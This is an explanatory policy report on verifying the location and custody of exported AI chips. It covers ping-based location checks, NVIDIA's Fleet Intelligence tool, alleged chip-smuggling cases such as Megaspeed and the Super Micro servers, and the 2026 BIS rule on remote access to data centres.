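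Most internet traffic runs through fibre, so the lower speed gives the more realistic limit. But radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed, so only the larger limit holds for every possible route. Real replies are slower than either speed suggests, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 20 milliseconds, that alone would add 3,000 km to the limit at the vacuum speed. Every reply sets a valid limit, so the landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply to get the tightest one.

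Using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply in 5 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 13. At the fibre speed, the chip must be within 500 km of Singapore and 1,300 km of Bangkok. This rules out Singapore itself, which is about 1,430 km from Bangkok. The area where the two circles overlap covers a large part of the Malay Peninsula, including Kuala Lumpur, but also a strip of Sumatra, in Indonesia. At the vacuum speed, both circles are 50% wider, and the chip could be in Singapore. A third landmark in Kuala Lumpur would help far more than a better formula, because a reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 150 km of that landmark even at the vacuum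 speed.

Accuracy therefore depends on how close the landmarks are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 experiment with a median error below 100 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart, or to tell the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru from Singapore, just across the strait.

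### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A company can delay a chip's response but can't make a signal travel faster than light, which an opinion article in the Washington Examiner counts as a strength of the method. Tampering with the delay can only enlarge the area where the chip might be, and an area that grew to include hostile territory would look suspicious.

For the same reason, delay can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. If a landmark in Shanghai gets a reply after 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Europe, or it could be next door, with an operator who delayed the reply. To show that a chip is not in China, its owner needs a fast reply to a landmark outside the country. The Singapore reply in the example took five milliseconds, which is fast enough because mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, and a round trip would take over 13 milliseconds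 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Export officials often need no more than that. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, treats showing that chips are outside restricted countries as a separate problem. It says this feature is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that a more ambitious scheme would require resolving several open issues first. CNAS (2025) likewise proposes software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Under both proposals, an owner with nothing to hide would want its chips to answer quickly.

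Internet addresses are a much weaker guide to location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported 32 NVIDIA B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). Lava warned that this "is not definitive", because an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. An operator could also hide a chip in China behind an address in Malaysia. A fast signed reply is much harder to fake, because the device that replies must be close to the landmark and hold the chip's key.

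### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already sells chips that can support location checks and has written software to run them. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional tool that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA named the tool Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

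A customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program sends data from the GPUs to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) lists the data as power use, temperature, hardware state and configuration, and network delay. NVIDIA promotes the tool mainly for managing equipment. Customers can use it to see all their GPUs in one place, confirm that nobody has tampered with them and spot any that are failing.

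The signed part of the check doesn't cover every chip. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of NVIDIA hardware but supports attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the widely used H100, so an auditor would have to trust the customer's software for those chips. The limit seems to be in NVIDIA's tool, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s.

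On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify to the Senate about diverted chips, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule applies to some of these companies, while *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) says it applies to neoclouds in general. The companies covered will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

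The announcement left out much of what an official would need to know. According to Voltgrid News, it gave no starting date, did not list the chip models and did not explain what happens to a company that refuses. NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company has checked the figure, and NVIDIA did not say how many of its chips are in use. For comparison, if each chip cost $30,000, the $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed would amount to about 150,000 chips.

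Fleet Intelligence provides evidence of custody as well as location, because a neocloud whose chips respond probably still has them. But it covers only the chips that the neocloud connects. If a company bought 8,192 chips, sold 64 and connected the other 8,128, every connected chip would pass. An auditor would notice the missing 64 only by comparing the result with an independent list of what the company had bought. NVIDIA's invoices could supply part of that list, but many of its chips are sold through server builders and distributors, so a register with matched reports would be more complete. NVIDIA would also be checking customers whose future orders it wants, so an authority has good reason to run some landmarks of its own.

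### Costs, and the case for combining checks

CSET compared ways of verifying chip locations in a study that Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) dates to September 2026. CSET judged ping-based checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods, and found ping-based checks more cost-effective. It concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections.

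The ranking is easy to believe when there are many chips. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, seeing each of Fleet Intelligence's 100,000 GPUs once a year would take 100 inspectors, while a few servers could challenge all of them every day. IAPS estimated that a delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million, about the price of 33 chips, to set up and run for several years. That estimate covers only the checking system, and a government would also have to pay people to follow up on chips that failed.

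Delay-based location checks work well with inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the delay-based checks as a first line of detection, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Suppose an authority challenges 100,000 chips and 1,000 don't respond within a week. Most of these are switched off or under repair, but a smuggler has taken 20 of them. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from all 100,000, they would have about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Picking just 150 at random from the 1,000 that didn't respond would raise that chance to about 96%. The smuggler could keep the stolen chips off that list by leaving them connected, but their replies would then arrive too late to have come from where the chips should be.

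Much of this gain comes from the signature, so an authority that recorded only custody could get that part too. A monthly challenge without a timer would produce the same list of chips that failed to respond, but it would miss a chip that had left the country and still responded over the internet.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

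Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account therefore rests on Foster's memory of a conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. The association also has an interest, since its members would have to build the feature and pay for it.

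Other evidence supports Foster on the basic engineering. When he made a similar claim in 2025, independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that NVIDIA would only need to update its chips' firmware, because they already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks. Fleet Intelligence is further evidence against the claim that the idea can't work at all.

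"Untested" is the stronger part of the association's objection. The customers who installed Fleet Intelligence before the new requirement chose to do so and had little reason to deceive it. A neocloud that must pass an audit to keep receiving chips may have a strong reason to. Success with willing customers is therefore weak evidence that the software would catch cheating, though it is good evidence that the software runs.

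The two sides may also have different tasks in mind. A few landmarks and a working signature are enough to show that a cooperative company's chip is in South-East Asia. Showing that a chip is in one particular building, when an owner with a government's resources is trying to defeat the check, requires more accuracy than CSET reports and may require more security than current chips have. As drafted, the bill would also accept site inspections or company declarations in place of signals, so doubts about ping-based checks alone would not make compliance impossible.

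NVIDIA has also questioned the need for tracking. In October it told MIT Technology Review that governments and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion" of its controlled products. That could be true of the cases found so far, but they could still be a poor guide to the total, since location checks are meant to find diverted chips that would otherwise go undetected.

### Who sees the data

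China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States a back door, or hidden way into the chips. TRT World reports that NVIDIA firmly denies this. A location check needs only a signed reply and gives nobody the power to switch a chip off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause that would prevent the law from being read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a set area. That clause may reassure an American customer more than the Chinese government, which has no say over later changes to US law.

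How much a check reveals depends on its design. To enforce an export rule, an official may need to know only that a chip is within 500 km of Singapore. The landmark could report a pass or fail and delete the exact timing. The Washington Examiner article argues in the bill's favour that companies would have to detect and report suspected diversions but not hand over confidential information.

Besides a pass or fail result, Fleet Intelligence collects much more data, such as power use and temperature. These indicate how hard a chip is working, so a competitor with access could guess when a large training run began. Lava found its 32 B300s through similar data from another NVIDIA monitoring program, which individual operators' servers had exposed publicly with no password required. The exposed data identified more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. A compulsory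 tool that sends every foreign neocloud's data to one service would give an intruder a single, richer target.

Better accuracy also makes the location data more sensitive. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, far too large an area to give a thief an address, but someone with satellite photographs could probably find a large data centre within it. An authority that wanted to keep addresses out of its custody register would have good reason to choose a less precise check and to keep the results only briefly.

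### Silence, keys and users

Timing checks can't locate a chip that has no power or network connection. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, or it may be in a warehouse, so the authority needs a deadline after which someone must explain the lack of response, and it needs to know whom to ask.

The check also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer in a permitted place could then answer for the chip with the right timing. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprint test to address this weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should adopt hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, as with the IAEA's seals, rather than wait for chips that nobody can break into. It also distinguishes between commercial cheats, well-funded groups and governments. On this view, ping-based checks may already be useful against an ordinary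 smuggler but still too weak for a treaty between rival states.

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not who owns or uses it. The table gives what signed replies, with and without a timer, would show after each of five events involving a chip that Company A owns in Dublin.

| Event | Signed reply alone | Signed reply with timing |
|---|---|---|
| Company A moves the chip to Frankfurt | Still arrives | Comes sooner to a landmark in Frankfurt, later to one in Dublin |
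| Company A sells it to Company B, which keeps it in the same rack | Still arrives | No change |
| A smuggler takes it to China and connects it | Still arrives | Comes too late for Dublin |
| A smuggler takes it to China and keeps it offline | Stops | Stops |
| A Chinese company rents it over the internet | Still arrives | No change |

Timing a chip's replies makes the greatest difference to a custody record when a smuggled chip is still connected. If replies weren't timed, a custodian could secretly send its chips abroad and still pass every challenge, as long as the new holder let the chips respond. Timing would force the custodian to explain why chips it claimed to hold in Ireland had stopped replying fast enough.

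A failed location check provides a chip number and a reason for suspicion. CNAS expects location software to show which devices were smuggled and which exporters and later buyers handled them. The signal can identify the device, but tracing those companies requires a record of who sold it to whom.

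## What do diversion cases show about each kind of record?

Prosecutors and journalists have described several alleged diversions of AI chips in enough detail that we can ask when a custody record or a location record would have raised an alarm in each case, and compare that date with what happened. The value of an earlier alarm depends partly on how many chips smugglers take to China, which is disputed.

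### The scale of smuggling

The CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, a real cloud company in South-East Asia buys in bulk and sends part of its stock to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such cloud companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. These assumptions allow for anywhere from 4,000 to 990,000 diverted chips a year, which helps explain why the final range is so wide. The simulation gives a 75% chance that only the first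 route was in major use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

The inputs are rough, drawn from news investigations and 132 listings on Chinese websites, some of which were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist also expect their model to understate how hard smuggling is, because they focused on ways it could succeed. In 2023, before most of the evidence appeared, they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their median estimate rose elevenfold after journalists reported much larger deals.

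Epoch AI has since added up specific allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025 these came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates China had imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI calls the total "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Courts have tested few of the allegations, and the total leaves out any diversions that nobody has noticed.

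NVIDIA's description of known diversion as "insignificant" is hard to reconcile with that total, unless the company rejects most of the allegations or is comparing them with its worldwide sales. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that an NVIDIA spokesman said in November 2025 that data centres are so large and complex that smuggling is very difficult and risky, and that NVIDIA doesn't support or repair restricted products. These are real obstacles for a buyer that wants thousands of matching chips. But the news investigations that Grunewald and Fist reviewed suggest that smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States. If smuggling were as hard as NVIDIA says, the price would probably be much higher.

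Even if smuggled chips are a small share of NVIDIA's sales, they could still matter to China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

### A property company in Tampa

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export NVIDIA GPUs to China. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the defendants bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that two of them owned and that never handled property deals. A third defendant's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied GPUs. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), the group also ordered chips through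 a second US company. Prosecutors say the defendants lied about where the chips were going and sent them through Malaysia and Thailand.

The indictment describes four exports. The first two brought 400 A100s (the model before the H100) to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department did not disclose in its announcement what first alerted investigators. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) still described the exports as allegations, and no plea or verdict appears to have followed.

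A custody record could have alerted officials before the first export. Prosecutors allege that the supplier was part of the conspiracy, so its report of the sale would have matched Janford's, but the register would then have shown a property company holding hundreds of AI chips. Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney for the district, called this "a round peg in a square hole", according to Axelbank's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. An official could have asked to see the chips in Tampa more than a year before the arrests, without needing a foreign government's permission.

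That alarm depends on the buyer choosing its name carelessly. Axelbank reports that one defendant tried in May to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". A buyer that had called itself a cloud company from the start would have looked ordinary, and officials would have had to rely on a later inspection. Janford could also have reported selling the chips to a company in Malaysia and had a partner there confirm the sale. The register would then have listed the Malaysian company as the custodian, but US officials would have found that company much harder to question.

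The case is weaker evidence for a law requiring location verification than it seems. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in a statement reported by The Edge Singapore that it showed the need for one. But the only chips that allegedly reached China were A100s, which are too old for NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool, and a new requirement on exports would do little about old chips already on the second-hand market. Location checks would have been more useful for the H100s and H200s if they had arrived and somebody had connected them.

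### Servers bought in South-East Asia

A much larger case followed in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun over servers assembled in the United States. All three had links to the server maker Super Micro, which Liaw co-founded. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors refer to the company only as a "U.S. manufacturer" and that it is not a defendant.

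The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that, according to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia was the buyer on paper of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least about $510 million allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. In another reported deal, 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers would have contained roughly 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

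In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers, which were supposedly still in storage. Prosecutors allege that they had already gone to China and that Sun helped deceive the officer. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive.

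Matched reporting would not have detected this diversion. The sale to the South-East Asian company was real, so the manufacturer's report and the buyer's confirmation would have agreed. But for the servers that allegedly left by mid-May, the 30-day deadline for reading chip numbers from the running servers would have passed by mid-June, six months before the inspection. The buyer could have asked for more time, saying the servers were in storage. That excuse would have become less believable as the total grew, because $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips at the same price, and few honest companies leave that many unused.

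Location checks would have made the deadline harder to evade, because servers switched on in China could have sent a valid signed reply, but it would have arrived too late to have come from Thailand. Investigators would still have needed sales records to connect the chips that failed the check to one buyer.

A record of addresses without such checks would have been much weaker, because it would have shown the servers at the buyer's claimed warehouse until someone visited.

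### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is a harder test because officials have not established that any diversion took place. C4ADS counted $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware imported by the company. In October 2025 the New York Times put its purchases at roughly $2 billion. Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed in a letter to the Commerce Secretary as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company. NVIDIA denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* in Tom's Hardware.

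Investigators suspect that Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, sent chips on to China. They separately suspect that the chips stayed in South-East Asia but served Chinese customers over the internet. Cherney, writing for Reuters, summarised the New York Times's report as saying that chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to serve customers in China remotely. A record that would reveal shipments to China may be useless for detecting remote use, and vice versa.

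Officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. This comparison needs both kinds of record, because it sets the company's total against the capacity of each site. Megaspeed's imports imply roughly 150,000 chips, which would draw 225 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, so an official could check whether the company's known sites had that much power.

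The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to the company until May 2025, according to a US government statement of 16 November 2026 reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That month, BIS officials and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore police have been investigating suspected breaches of Singapore law. The US statement announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

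A custody register would have shown officials Megaspeed's total on the day they opened the case, including chips it had bought through resellers. The company announced a full inventory only on 12 November 2026, after hiring a US law firm to carry it out. It says compliance has always been a priority but has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each chip had been linked to a custodian since purchase, officials could have checked the inventory against an independent list.

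The register could not have shown whether Speedmatrix moved the chips out of Malaysia while keeping custody of them. Malaysia's trade ministry has been trying to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any hardware, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that it did. Regular location checks could answer most of that question within days, for chips that support them. A dated location history could also show whether a shipment came before or after July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced US chips.

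Neither record would settle the suspicion about remote use, because renting computing power to Chinese customers would change neither the custodian nor the country.

### How soon each record would have raised an alarm

The table assumes that a register and location checks were already in force, and that officials followed up every alarm.

| Case | Custody record alone | Location record alone | Both | What happened |
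|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Before October 2024, if someone questioned the buyer's business | Probably never for the A100s | No sooner than custody alone | Arrests in November 2025 |
| South-East Asian buyer | Mid-June 2025, unless the servers answered from China | Mid-June 2025, with timed checks and a deadline for the first reply | Mid-June 2025, with the buyer's name attached | Inspection in December 2025, charges in March 2026 |
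| Megaspeed, possible re-export | A total in 2024, but no sign of a move | Within days of a move, if the chips support checks | Within days, with a total to compare with each site's capacity | Unresolved in November 2026 |
| Megaspeed, remote use | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Unresolved in November 2026 |

Custody records are most useful in the Tampa case because the suspicious fact was the buyer's identity. In the larger case, the buyer looked more plausible and the main evidence of diversion was that the chips were missing, so a hardware check would have helped more than the register entry.

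These dates are optimistic. The Commerce Department received a warning about Megaspeed in 2024 but did not carry out an on-site check until June 2025. Better records would have saved officials the time needed to assemble the sales history, but officials would still have needed staff and Singapore's cooperation. Grunewald and Fist count six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. They also report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit BIS's investigations inside China, so an alarm is most useful while the chips are still in the country where the buyer claims to keep them.

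Grunewald and Fist propose recording both custody and location. They drafted a rule requiring the owner to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items change owner or address within three months, if a foreign company or place is involved. Each report would list serial numbers and name the new owner and whoever owns or operates the new location. Even a move between two buildings of the same company would count. The report would be due by the end of the following month, so BIS might not learn of a 1 May sale until 30 June.

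In the alleged cases, the draft rule would have been more useful for giving investigators leads than for alerting them to smuggling. It makes the previous owner responsible for reporting a change of ownership. In the South-East Asian case, the manufacturer would have had to report the first sale, but the suspected smuggler would have had to report the shipment to China. The new owner would not have to confirm anything. The 400 A100s from Tampa left in two exports over about four months, which was probably enough to exceed the threshold, but a careful smuggler could send fewer than 100 at a time. The rule also does not count leases as changes of ownership, so Speedmatrix would not have had to report customers who rented its chips.

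### The cases nobody has detected

Researchers can study only the diversions that somebody noticed, which may be the ones that left the best records. The Tampa buyer had an unsuitable name, and Megaspeed's imports did not seem to fit its data centres. A smuggler who chose a believable business and bought no more than its buildings could hold would leave neither clue. The cases therefore probably overstate how often a register would catch a smuggler. They may also overstate the value of custody records in particular, because prosecutors must identify the people and companies they charge, and an indictment describes buyers and sellers more fully than the chips' movements.

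In the second route of Grunewald and Fist's simulation, a cloud company with real customers could buy 20,000 chips, keep half and export the rest. Its purchases would look normal and its name would be genuine, so an official reading the register would find nothing odd until an inspector counted the chips or the exported chips failed a location check.

Charges can also come years after the alleged conduct. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that in October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian computer company over servers worth more than $300 million that he allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024. In November Singapore charged a director over the purchase of 917 servers in 41 transactions, the first in May 2024. Cases from 2025 and 2026 will probably keep emerging for years, so the US government's tally of 17 defendants in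 six chip-smuggling investigations is a better measure of enforcement so far than of the current rate of smuggling.

Random audits would give a better measure than counting cases, because inspectors would check chips whether or not anyone suspected diversion. Suppose they drew 300 serial numbers from a million exported chips and could not find six of the chips. The best estimate would be that 2% were missing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 7,000 to 43,000 chips. That is much narrower than the range from Grunewald and Fist's simulation. Some of the missing chips might have been lost or scrapped rather than smuggled. Inspectors would also need an up-to-date list of holders to know where to look.

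## Can custody records reach customers who rent chips remotely?

Custody and location records can both miss remote use of the kind suspected at Megaspeed, even when the cloud company is honest. Suppose Company A owns and runs 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur. It bought them lawfully, the register lists it as their custodian, and the chips respond to location checks on time. An AI developer in Shanghai rents 800 of them and trains a model from its own office. Both records are still correct, but neither contains the developer's name. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) uses a similar case to warn that having servers in a friendly country is no longer enough to show that a company is obeying US export law.

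The real user can also be one step further away. Company A might rent the chips to a start-up in Singapore, which trains the model for the Shanghai developer and sends the developer the finished files. Company A's customer list would then show only the start-up.

For years US law appeared to allow such rentals. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as controls on China tightened, partly because of data centres built to serve Chinese customers and probably also because of smuggling.

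### What a cloud company can check

A cloud company opens its customers' accounts and bills them, so it knows more about them than a chip register could. It can establish a customer's legal identity and trace its owners, which banks call "know your customer" checks. It can also measure how much computing power the customer rents and for how long. An authority can require the company to keep this information for a set period and to report certain customers or amounts of computing power.

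Unlike a custody record, a tenant record could link a customer to an amount of computing power at a particular company rather than to specific chips, and leave the custodian responsible for the chips themselves. Cloud software assigns chips to jobs automatically, so a customer that rents 800 chips may get a different 800 next week. Recording every change by serial number would create a huge amount of data that an export official would have little use for.

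In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed checks of this kind for US cloud companies. The rule would have required the companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked before the department finished the rule.

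Later rules required chip buyers and sellers to do more of the checking. A January 2026 BIS rule on sales to China of chips in roughly the H200's class required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A November 2026 BIS rule goes much further, requiring chip sellers to ask about the customers of data centres anywhere in the world.

### The worldwide control on data centres

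The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".

Its main control requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain foreign data centres. The requirement applies when the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to covered companies. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes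 China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre could provide covered companies with up to 757 H100s without exceeding it. According to calculations in the National Law Review, 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s would be enough to exceed the threshold.

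WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let a company buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But that figure counted chips shipped to a customer, whereas the new threshold counts the computing power that covered companies can use.

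The threshold limits how fast covered companies can compute, but not for how long. A tenant that kept 757 H100s busy for a year, at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, close to the 10^25 in Shavit's example of a training run that inspectors might look for. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $20 million. The largest training runs now use many times more operations, so the rule mostly restricts work near the frontier and allows substantial models below it.

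The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centers as separate sites that a network joins into a single pool. If three linked sites each gave a Chinese company 300 H100s, the total would be 900, and the operator's suppliers would need a licence.

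The customer, however, might be able to split its order. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies. It has 2,100 chips, or about 33 million TPP, but each company provides only 11 million. If the developer used all three groups for one training run, BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but none of the cloud companies would know about the other two contracts. A shared tenant record that added up rentals by ultimate parent would show the total. The rule doesn't create one, though it does require sellers to obtain evidence of each data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS.

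### Later changes, customer checks and exemptions

The control still applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt gives a Chinese company access to 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, and the customer asks for 300 more. The total would rise to 12.7 million, so the operator would need a licence before agreeing. No chip would move or change owner, but BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", a legal category usually used for goods changing hands within a foreign country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement applies even if the operator took no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that sellers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about the requirement.

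To show that it lacked "knowledge", a seller has to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use, according to a note in the rule that Holland & Knight quote. Megaspeed's case suggests why BIS wanted this presumption. Under the new rule, NVIDIA would have had to ask the company who its tenants were and who controlled them, and a refusal to answer would have been a reason to stop the sale.

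The rule also covers the Singapore start-up in the earlier example. BIS says in the rule's introduction that the control applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a covered company or provides models to it. This closes an obvious loophole, but it means the seller must find out about a relationship two contracts away from its own.

The licence requirement doesn't apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on social media, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

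Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports to them. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman think it probably means more than 12 million TPP, but an operator just below that figure can't be sure it doesn't need a licence.

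### Licences for five countries

A second control depends on the chips' destination. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, however the chips will be used. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight report a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain approved organisations.

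The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) lists what a report must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month.

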